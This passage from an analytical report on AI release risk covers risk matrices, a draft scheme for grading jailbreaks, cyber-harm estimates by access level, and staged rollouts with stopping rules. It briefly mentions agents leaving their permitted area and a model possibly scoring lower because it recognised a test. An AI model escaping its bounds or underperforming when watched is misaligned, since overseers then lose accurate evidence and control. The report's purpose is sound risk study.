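Better bands would not remove the problem entirely. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. For example, a matrix might split likelihood and loss, each measured from 0 to 1, into two bands at 0.5. A risk with likelihood 0.6 and loss 0.15 is rated "medium" because its likelihood is high, and its expected loss is 0.09. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and loss 0.35 is rated "low", but its expected loss is 0.14. If likelihood and loss always add up to 0.75, every "medium" risk has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. Such reversals become likely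 when severe events are rarer than mild ones, which is the usual pattern in crime and probably in AI misuse.

Failure mode and effects analysis has a similar weakness. Engineers list the ways each part can fail, score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and traditionally multiply the three scores. A deadly failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a moderate one with three scores of 4 gets 64 and ranks higher. The scores are only ranks, so a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2, but multiplying them treats it as twice as bad. The thousand possible combinations also produce only 120 different products, so many dissimilar failures get the same result.

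Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that qualitative ratings generally leave out dependence between events. A matrix would rate storms separately, but in her example three of them met off New England and did far more damage together than they would have one after another.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

A November 2026 draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, extends scoring to AI safeguards. The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework grades jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards) by how much they would help a cyber attacker. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3.

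| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools and models | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

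The sum determines a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain limits how low or high that rating can be. Without these limits, a well-known trick that gets a model to flood a website with traffic could be rated too highly because it is easy to use, even though criminals can already buy that service elsewhere.

Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities if every step on every scale stands for the same factor. Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, with levels from 0 to 4, and calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", meaning that each level should be several times more serious than the last. Whether a step in scope matters as much as a step in discovery is an empirical question. Suppose two jailbreaks both score 2 for gain and 2 for deployment. The first scores 3 for scope and 1 for discovery, and the second scores 1 for scope and 3 for discovery,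 so both total 8. To use invented factors, if a step in scope doubles the harm and a step in discovery brings in ten times as many attackers, the second jailbreak has 25 times the expected loss of the first.

Under Anthropic's draft, assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes much worse in combination with others. Assessors' judgment then accounts for the dependence that the sum leaves out, but two jailbreaks at the same level may have reached it for different reasons.

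The purpose of the Forum's ratings is to find the most serious weaknesses and decide which to fix first, according to Kumari's news report *Explained* (9 November 2026). Rough scores may be good enough for that, but a release decision also requires the number of attacks and the loss from each, which the scores don't include. A developer therefore cannot add up ten medium ratings and compare the total with a limit. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

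### From risks to release options

For a release decision, the developer has to compare the same harms under different forms of access. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do this for cyber attacks with a model that builds on SaferAI's method. For each kind of attack, they define

expected harm = attempts per year × P(success) × harm per success

The method subtracts the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, then sums the differences over all kinds of attack. A scaling value, set to 1 for general access, then adjusts the total for each release condition.

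Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI came to $16.6 billion in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of a whole country.

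In the phishing row, 80 million attempts a year succeed 10 percent of the time and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. AI adds 20 percent more attempts, which succeed 12 percent of the time:

0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The ten rows add up to $67.9 billion a year for general access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026. The next table shows the scaling values for three of the five attacker classes, and the resulting harm.

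| Release condition | Low-skilled attackers | Groups that attack large companies | States | Added harm per year | With a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to 271.6 billion |
| General access | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to 135.8 billion |
| General access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to 78.7 billion |
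| Gated access ("trusted API") | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to 0.63 billion |
| Internal use | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with reference levels of $500 million and $1 billion a year. To stay below them, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 0.7 or 1.5 percent, respectively, of its level under general access. Only internal use clearly stays below both reference levels. Gated access might too, if independent audits confirmed that the identity checks, monitoring and other controls work as well as assumed in the table.

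They stress that these numbers are illustrations. The scaling values come only from their own judgment, and they chose the figures in the ten rows to add up to $500 billion. They advise against using any of this in a release decision without independent validation. The $1 billion level comes from a California law about single incidents, whereas the model adds up a year of attacks, most of them small frauds.

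### What drives the result

The order of the release conditions is an assumption, because it is already built into the scaling values. The calculation shows how large the gaps between conditions are and how far each condition is from the reference levels.

An AI model's capability has surprisingly little effect on the estimated harm. Anterola and colleagues measure capability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. In their risk model, this result affects only the estimates for attacks on large companies. The added harm under general access would still be $49.9 billion for an AI model that never completes the simulation, and about $80 billion for one that always does. Both figures are far above the $1 billion limit. If the calibration is right, general access to much weaker AI models already exceeds the limit many times over.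 A developer could not tell from the risk model whether those releases were mistakes, the estimates for petty crime are too high, or the limit is unsuitable for a yearly total.

The calculation also departs from the subtraction in the formula because it counts only the additional attempts, which assumes that existing attackers gain nothing. If they also succeeded 12 percent of the time, the figure in the phishing row would rise from $19.2 billion to $35.2 billion.

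Anterola and colleagues have two estimates of the success rate for attacks on large companies. Their simulation gives 0.60, while multiplying the step probabilities in SaferAI's ransomware scenario gives 0.084. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure would still leave the total for general access at about $52 billion.

The result for gated access is more fragile. The assumed exposure to groups that attack large companies is 0.9 percent of that under general access. At 5 percent, the total would be $1.05 billion and gated access would fail. To show what auditors would need to measure, Anterola and colleagues split the scaling value s into parts:

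s = access × capability kept × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of such attackers get an account, the model keeps 90 percent of its usefulness to them, rate limits halve their activity and monitoring misses 20 percent of what remains. With leakage of 0.001, s is 0.01. If monitoring missed 40 percent, s would be 0.019. Leakage, such as stolen weights, is added to the product of the other four factors, so stricter identity checks cannot reduce it.

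### Why the biological estimate has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but stop before calculating a result. They can check estimates of attempts, success rates and losses for cyber attacks against some record. But the yearly number of sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a whole attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. An expert panel could make the estimates more consistent, but there would be no outcomes to test them against.

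One analysis divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiplies their probabilities of success. AI models help most with information, which is seldom the obstacle. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the first stage already succeeds 90 percent of the time. Perfect advice on that stage would then raise the attack's overall probability of success by at most 11 percent, whereas raising the success rate of a stage that requires practical skill from 1 to 10 percent would multiply the overall probability by ten. Existing tests concentrate on information and design, and none measures delivery by itself.

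The model's structure is uncertain too. Attackers may have several ways to acquire or deliver an agent, so those stages need OR gates, and multiplying the probabilities along a single path understates the risk. Better design tools and laboratory automation are also weakening the practical barriers.

Trials in which people plan an attack with and without a model come closest to measuring the whole sequence. In Anthropic's trials, participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The later Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for the ratios, so the differences between models may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have been less helpful because it recognised the test.

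Leaving a risk's expected loss blank in a ranking is dangerous because readers easily take the blank for zero. A developer can instead calculate how high the probability of the harm would have to be for the risk to rank first. For example, if an epidemic would cost $10 trillion (an invented figure), a yearly probability of about 0.7 percent would match the expected yearly loss of $67.9 billion from cyber attacks. Specialists may be able to judge whether the probability is above or below that level even if they cannot estimate it.

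### Losses that an average hides

With heavy-tailed losses, a few enormous events account for much of the total. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss. For α above 1,

mean loss = α × m / (α − 1)

If m is $1 million, the mean is $2 million at α = 2 but $11 million at α = 1.1, where the largest 1 percent of events cause about two thirds of all losses. At α = 1 the mean is infinite. A record of ordinary incidents may include none of the largest events, so the average of past losses will usually underestimate the mean. Capping losses, for example at the value of everything there is to lose, makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on the cap.

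Paté-Cornell considers expected loss insufficient for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. Decision analysts represent this attitude with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose someone regards a loss ten times as large as twenty times as bad. B's lead over A then grows from a factor of 5 to about 65, and the chance that the order reverses drops from 12 percent to about 0.1 percent. The decision maker's values can therefore make a ranking firm when the data alone would leave it in doubt.

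Yearly figures also understate the difference between harm a developer can stop and harm it cannot. In Anterola and colleagues' table, open weights cause twice as much harm per year as general access. If the developer noticed the damage and withdrew general access after three months, the loss at the table's yearly rate would be $17 billion. Open weights would stay in circulation and cost $407 billion over three years, 24 times as much.

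The ranking can also depend on who bears the loss. A company that could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt has no financial reason to count the other $480 billion of B. Even with the mean probability, its expected cost from B is about $5 million, half that of A. The company's accountants would therefore rank A as the larger risk and the public would rank B as the larger, even if they agreed on every probability.

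### Benefits left out of the sum

Anterola and colleagues set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, although the abilities that help attackers also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. They acknowledge that this assumption matters most for phishing and other mass attacks, which account for 73 percent of the total harm and where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented half of that harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain.

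Other benefits can change the choice of release condition. Suppose, for illustration, that general access brings $75 billion a year in benefits and gated access brings $5 billion. After subtracting the illustrative harms, general access has a net benefit of $7.1 billion and gated access $4.7 billion. If the benefits of general access were $60 billion instead, it would do more harm than good. This comparison ignores that customers and the developer receive most of the benefits while other people suffer many of the losses. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) accordingly treats acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit as a matter for public debate.

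### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total harm people might do with a model. Marginal risk is the part they could not have done without it. Marginal risk therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison, and the Frontier Model Forum calls the choice of baseline an open question.

Anterola and colleagues use a world without AI as their baseline, while the two jailbreak drafts use the tools available at the time of assessment. Anthropic illustrates the effect of this choice with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

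Measuring risk against currently available tools is sensible for deciding what to fix, since blocking help that everyone already has prevents little harm. But because this baseline moves, it can leave a large risk out of every developer's estimate. If three companies offer equally capable models, each can correctly claim that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, even though the three together cause the full harm. A moving baseline can also hide gradual growth. If each new model adds 10 percent to the risk of the one before, ten releases raise it 2.6-fold without any single large increase. A developer can avoid both mistakes by reporting the risk of each release option against both currently available tools and those available on a fixed date.

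### Rules that need fewer probabilities

Some decision rules do not require a single best estimate of B's probability. One is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the option that would have been best in hindsight, and the developer chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the developer must choose between removing A, removing B and halving both. The middle columns show the expected loss prevented, in millions of dollars, for three possible probabilities of B.

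| Option | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 490 |
| Remove B | 5 | 50 | 500 | 5 |
| Halve both | 7.5 | 30 | 255 | 245 |

Like expected loss, the rule favours removing B, but it does so without weighing the three probabilities against one another. The result still depends on the chosen range. If the rule ignored probabilities and compared only the losses of $100 million and $500 billion, it would favour removing B even if B were almost impossible.

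Robust decision making, which analysts at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term planning, looks for options that do acceptably well under many different assumptions. If the developer insists on preventing at least $7 million in every case, removing B fails and halving both passes, with far more to gain than removing A if B is likely. The analyst then searches for the conditions under which an option does badly. Removing B does worse than removing A when

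probability of B × share of B that the measure removes < 2 in 100,000

If the measure removes only a fifth of B, the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000, which equals the panel's median. The developer would then learn more from testing the measure than from asking the panel again.

The most reliable part of Anterola and colleagues' result is that the expected loss from general access exceeds $1 billion, because this holds throughout their range of cybercrime costs, from $100 billion to $1 trillion. However, this varies only one of many uncertain inputs. For AI that automates AI research, they do not estimate the harm. They instead propose a limit on the speed of progress of five times the earlier trend, sustained for at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the trend. This limit avoids guessing at probabilities, but it gives no way to compare this risk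 with that of cyber attacks.

Minimax regret can select the less cautious release option, because it counts forgone benefits as regret. If the benefit of general access lies anywhere between $30 billion and $120 billion, and the other figures from the earlier example stay the same, the largest regret is $42.6 billion for general access and $47.4 billion for gated access, so the rule selects general access. If the upper limit is $100 billion instead, the largest regret for gated access falls to $27.4 billion and the rule selects gated access. The decision then depends on the highest estimate of the benefits, which often comes from the company that wants to release the model.

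## How much exposure each release stage should allow

A developer that cannot estimate a risk before release can still limit its losses by allowing a small amount of use, recording what happens and then deciding whether to allow more. The size of each stage determines how much harm it can do and how much the developer can learn from it. Wortman and Kee recommend a gradual increase to full production partly because of undiscovered failures.

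Software companies already release ordinary updates in stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes releases in which a company gives an update to a randomly chosen share of its users, compares them with the rest, and raises the share if nothing goes wrong. Many companies set the increases by rough guidelines or a fixed schedule, such as the seven-day one in Apple's App Store. An AI developer needs to know how large an increase its results so far can support.

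### How far a clean stage reaches

Suppose failures occur at random at a constant rate λ (a Poisson model), and the developer starts from the Jeffreys prior, which for a rate is proportional to 1/√λ. After exposure T without a failure, the probability density of λ is proportional to λ^(−1/2) × e^(−λT). The chance of no failure over a further exposure of m × T is e^(−λmT) for any given λ. Averaging this over the density gives

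P(no failure in the next m × T) = √[T / (T + mT)] = 1 / √(1 + m)

| Next stage, as a multiple of all use so far | Chance of no failure | Average number of failures if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95 percent | 0.05 |
| 1 | 71 percent | 0.5 |
| 10 | 30 percent | 5 |
| 100 | 10 percent | 50 |

T cancels out, so these odds are the same after a thousand clean runs as after a billion. If a single failure would be intolerable, a small stage without failures cannot by itself justify a much larger one.

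Smaller steps let a developer halt at the first failure, which cuts the average number of failures in a tenfold stage from five to 0.7, provided the developer notices that failure at once. The chance of completing the stage without any failure stays at 30 percent, whether the developer takes it in one jump or in twenty parts.

If use doubles every month, each month brings about as many runs as all earlier months combined, so the chance of a first failure in the coming month stays at 29 percent however many months have passed without one. If one failure has already occurred, the chance of another in a stage that doubles the total number of runs is 65 percent.

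The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) describes a hypothetical assessor reviewing the machine's record the day before the first incident. Under the paper's rough assumptions, the machine had by then given about 50,000 treatments without an accident. By the rule of three, that record supports an upper bound of 6 accidents per 100,000 treatments. The rate over the whole period was the same, with six incidents in roughly 100,000 treatments.

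### What the developer believed beforehand

The Jeffreys prior represents an assessor with almost no opinion about the failure rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence an accident-free record supports when the assessor has reasons to trust the system. They start with the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and use the least favourable prior for the remaining probability. The table below gives the initial confidence an assessor needs to be 95 percent sure that the next stage will be free of accidents.

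| Next stage, as a multiple of all use so far | Initial confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 82 percent |
| 5 | 92 percent |
| 10 | 93 percent |
| 100 | 95 percent |

When a stage increases exposure a hundredfold, the failure-free record adds almost nothing to what the assessor already believed. Bishop and colleagues find it plausible to be substantially confident that a system has no faults mainly when the system is very simple, so the table offers little support for expanding access to a frontier model.

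Aircraft are an example of how staged release can work when initial confidence is high. A new aircraft type might make a thousand test flights before certification and a hundred million or more flights in service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that an authority needs only enough confidence for the first six months of operating a small fleet. Those months then provide the evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are in service.

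Small release stages are best at exposing large errors in a safety argument. Strigini (2025) considers an argument that puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10 million per mission but has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong argument meant the true chance was 1 in 100, the overall risk would be about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A thousand missions without an accident would lower the estimate to about 1.5 in 10 million, because a system that fails once in 100 missions would almost never complete that many safely. If a wrong argument meant the true chance was 1 in 10,000, the same thousand missions would lower the estimate by only 9 percent.

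### Stages with a loss budget

A clean record goes much further when the developer can afford some failures. The expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out for language models. Turned around, this gives a limit on the next stage:

largest stage = loss budget / (loss per failure × upper bound on the failure rate)

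Suppose a million clean runs support a bound of 3 in a million, and the developer will accept an expected loss of $1 million.

| Loss per failure (invented) | Failures the budget covers | Largest next stage |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 33 million runs |
| $1 million | 1 | 330,000 runs |
| $1 billion | 0.001 | 330 runs |

The same record supports a 33-fold expansion for small losses and practically none for the largest.

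Li and colleagues also limit the chance of a bad outcome. Before the release, the company sets a total loss budget and the probability δ that it will tolerate of exceeding it. It can divide this tolerance equally among T stages:

tolerance per stage = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T)

If δ is 5 percent and there are five stages, each stage gets about 1 percent. The algorithm then chooses the largest next stage whose predicted chance of exceeding the remaining loss budget is no higher than that. Good results allow larger stages, and the release stops if the budget runs out. The method suits small, everyday losses across many users. It predicts losses from the averages and variances of outcomes so far, which contain almost no information about a disaster that has not yet happened.

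### What can justify a larger stage

For intolerable failures, the evidence has to come from events that are frequent enough to count and harmless enough to survive. Precursors meet both conditions if the developer can recover from them. The two quantities to estimate are

rate of harm = rate of precursors × probability that the remaining safeguards fail

Suppose an agent leaves its permitted area once in 100,000 runs, and the remaining safeguards would fail to contain it once in 1,000 such cases. The rate of harm is then 1 in 100 million runs. A stage of a million runs would almost certainly produce no harm, but the agent would leave its permitted area about ten times, enough for a rough estimate of how often this precursor occurs.

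The developer can estimate the other factor by testing the safeguards separately, without waiting for users to trigger them. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) does this for an aircraft safeguard meant to take over when machine-learned perception fails. The safeguard failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its initial estimated reliability is 75 percent. If it then failed in 2 of 10 uses in service, the combined estimate would be 32 successes in 42 trials, or 76 percent. Such tests should recreate the conditions that produce the precursors, because whatever lets an agent escape may also disable the next safeguard.

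Jones and colleagues suggest that a language model's developer could track the highest elicitation probability among incoming queries as another early signal, and use it to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

How far a developer should expand a release also depends on how quickly it can stop the harm. Suppose one run in 10 million causes damage and the developer needs eight days to notice and respond. On average, 0.8 further failures would occur in that time at a million runs a day, and 80 at 100 million. To expand a hundredfold without raising the loss per incident, the developer would have to notice and respond within about two hours.

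### A stopping rule and its two errors

With a stopping rule, a team decides in advance which observations will halt a stage. Without one, a team that wants to launch can explain away each warning as it arrives. A rule can fail by stopping an acceptable model (a false alarm) or by letting an unacceptable one continue (a missed alarm).

Suppose the developer would accept one precursor per 100,000 runs but not three, and plans a stage of 400,000 runs. It should expect 4 precursors from an acceptable model and 12 from an unacceptable one. For each possible limit on the number of precursors, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of rejecting the acceptable model and of passing the unacceptable one.

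| Stop when the count reaches | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 percent | 2 percent |
| 8 | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| 9 | 2 percent | 16 percent |

A limit of 8 keeps both errors below 10 percent. The developer can check the count every hour without raising the false-alarm rate. The count never falls, so it reaches 8 during the stage if and only if the final total would be at least 8. With an unacceptable model, the eighth precursor would occur on average about two thirds of the way through the stage.

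A stage can also be too small for its rule to work reliably. With 100,000 runs and a limit of 3, the developer would raise a false alarm 8 percent of the time but miss an unacceptable model 42 percent of the time. Poor monitoring raises the miss rate even more. If the developer detects only half of the precursors in the full stage, the chance of missing an unacceptable model under the limit of 8 rises from 9 to 74 percent.

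These figures assume that precursors occur independently. If agents influence one another, as in the AISI exercise, a single episode could exceed the limit, so the developer should decide beforehand whether to count runs or episodes. It might also add a rule to stop the stage immediately if any precursor gets past two safeguards.

### How vaccine trials limit exposure

Drug developers follow a similar sequence. Phase 1 trials test a new drug in a few people, mainly to check its safety and find a dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Monitoring continues after approval because some harms are too rare for the trials to detect.

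The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield caused such a harm. US authorities licensed it in 1998 to protect infants against severe diarrhoea. Within a year, vaccination stopped after 15 reports of intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part, according to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. The vaccine caused about one additional case per 10,000 infants. Safety data for a new vaccine usually cover 5,000 to 10,000 people. Even if all 10,000 had received RotaShield, there would have been a 37 percent chance of no additional case.

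Merck was then developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and designed a trial around this one harm. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial, which eventually enrolled about 70,000 infants, half of whom received a placebo. After each confirmed case, an independent board learned whether the infant had received the vaccine. The board could recommend stopping the trial as soon as the vaccinated group had significantly more cases than the placebo group within either 7 or 42 days of a dose.

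| True risk of the vaccine (simulated) | Chance of stopping early for safety |
|---|---|
| No increase | 6 percent |
| Same as RotaShield, according to one study | 85 percent |
| Same as RotaShield, according to another study | 91 percent |

So the false-alarm rate was 6 percent and the missed-alarm rate 9 to 15 percent, similar to the rates for the invented rule with a limit of 8. The trial also had a rule for success, which let the investigators finish after 60,000 infants if the data ruled out a more than tenfold increase in risk. Otherwise, they would add infants in groups of 10,000. They needed one more group, and found a similar risk with the vaccine and the placebo.

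Even this trial could not detect a small risk. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that studies in several countries after approval found about 1 to 6 additional cases per 100,000 infants given RotaTeq or a competing vaccine. At that rate, the 35,000 vaccinated infants in the trial would have had between 0.4 and 2 additional cases. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* confirms that clinical trials would not have detected the increase. Regulators had asked for further studies after approval. Two of these, with about 134,000 planned subjects in total, again had safety limits set in advance.

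An AI developer can copy the trial's independent board, its limits set in advance and its practice of treating general access as another monitored stage. It can also form a control group by leaving randomly chosen users on the previous model. The trial's follow-up would be harder to reproduce. Staff tracked more than 99.9 percent of the infants, and doctors had a clear definition of the harm, whereas a developer often cannot tell what a user did with an answer. With AI, the source of harm may also adapt to evade the board's review, which a bowel disease cannot do.

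### When a delay is worth its cost

Li and colleagues point out that slow releases make users wait longer for something useful, so some benefit is lost. The value of information is the improvement in the expected result from deciding after seeing new evidence. Waiting makes sense when this value exceeds the benefit lost to the delay.

Suppose general access would bring $3 billion in benefits over a year, but there is a 10 percent chance the model is dangerous and would cause a $20 billion loss. The developer could first run a three-month stage that catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly stops a safe one 10 percent of the time. For simplicity, the stage itself brings neither benefit nor harm. These figures are invented.

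| Decision | What happens | Probability | Result | Probability × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | The model is safe | 0.90 | $3 billion | $2.70 billion |
| | The model is dangerous | 0.10 | −$17 billion | −$1.70 billion |
| | **Total** | | | **$1.00 billion** |
| Run the stage first | Safe, and passes | 0.81 | $2.25 billion | $1.82 billion |
| | Safe, but a false alarm stops it | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
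| | Dangerous, and caught | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| | Dangerous, but missed | 0.02 | −$17.75 billion | −$0.36 billion |
| | **Total** | | | **$1.47 billion** |

The stage's result would be worth $1.09 billion if the developer could have it immediately, but the delay costs $0.62 billion, which leaves a gain of $0.47 billion. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is the best choice if the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 7 and 36 percent. Below that range, the developer should release at once. Above it, the developer should not release at all, because even a model that passed would be too risky.

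The gain disappears if the stage cannot tell dangerous models from safe ones. If it caught only 10 percent of dangerous models, the same as the share of safe models it wrongly flags, the total for waiting would fall to about $0.2 billion. A developer that only wants to look careful can therefore lose time and money on a stage with the wrong users.

### What early stages cannot reveal

Selected partners are a poor sample of hostile users. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter, and partners under contract differ from criminals much more than summer driving differs from winter driving. If general access brought ten times as many attackers per million runs, a tenfold increase in runs would count as a hundredfold one, and the chance of no failure would fall from 30 to 10 percent. During the partner stage, a developer can hire skilled attackers, which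 provides evidence about how well the safeguards resist attack but not about how many real attackers will come. Later, the developer can choose users at random from a waiting list.

An attacker who finds a weakness during gated access may also wait to exploit it until more people have access and the developer can no longer easily identify him. The developer therefore can't tell from a stage without incidents whether attackers are absent or waiting. An attacker who waits risks someone else reporting the weakness first, and the developer can increase that risk by paying for reports. The developer should still be able to reverse each expansion of access, and should not treat months without incidents as proof that nobody has found a weakness.

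Some harms appear only after the stage has ended. If only a fifth of harms would have been discovered by the time of the decision, a million clean runs count as 200,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is five times as high. The vaccine trial dealt with this by following infants for 42 days after each dose, although most of RotaShield's cases had occurred within a week. A developer can likewise wait before it counts a stage as clean. A few months may be enough for fraud, but preparing a biological attack could take longer than the model stays in service.

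After an update, evidence from earlier use still counts, but only in part. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of more winter driving levels off. The car itself stays the same in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

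An AI developer can preserve more evidence by keeping the model unchanged during a stage and testing changes to filters separately. If an urgent repair makes this impossible, the stage should restart with a smaller allowance.

A developer cannot enforce a loss budget on open weights, because nobody can recall them after release. A year of general access without serious harm is weak evidence that releasing the weights is safe, because the model's safeguards were still in place. Tests in which attackers freely retrain the model on the developer's own computers before the first download would be more relevant. If the attackers cause no serious harm in those tests, the upper bound given by the rule of three still depends on how many teams took part, and the number of people who may later try is unknown.

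## What developers and regulators require in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use numbers mainly to measure what a model can do, and people then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. With the methods described so far, a developer could set a limit on expected harm and keep every stage of a release below it. These companies do not decide releases this way, and no law in California, New York or the European Union requires them to.

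### Company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of capability in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

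Before a release, automated tests show whether the model reaches scores that OpenAI chose in advance as signs of these levels. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence. If the model is at High, the group must also judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

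OpenAI already collects some inputs for a risk estimate. For each safeguard, staff choose a way to measure how well it works and a minimum result, and they assess the risk that remains. Before release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the framework sets no maximum probability for such harm, so two reviewers could follow it and reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

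The framework also mixes a fixed baseline with a moving one. OpenAI measures High biological capability against the tools available in 2021. But if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements, provided that it announces the change, stays more protective than the other developer and judges that overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

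In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes, so they do not change the test for releases. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out safeguards for three stages: sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after an external release.

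Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy specified required safeguards for each AI Safety Level. Version 3, in force since February 2026, instead requires a "strong case for safety". For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic aims to make a strong argument that small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This standard addresses harm and not only capability, but it sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

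Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on its models as a whole every three to six months. The report is meant to cover risks that are large in absolute terms, even if other companies' models already create most of them. When Anthropic releases a new model, it describes what has changed since the last report. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critique in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that executives, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto big advances in capability. But he finds "no pre-deployment gate mechanism", and objects that Anthropic judges its own argument. The same objection would apply to a probability that only Anthropic calculated and checked.

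Google DeepMind also starts from a model's capabilities. Its framework, excerpted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), sets alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan.

| Developer | What triggers action | What the company then requires | Probability of harm in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A capability level | A judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None |
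| Anthropic | A capability level or a regular report | A "strong case", which Anthropic itself judges | None |
| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold | Internal approval of a response plan | None |

### What the laws leave open

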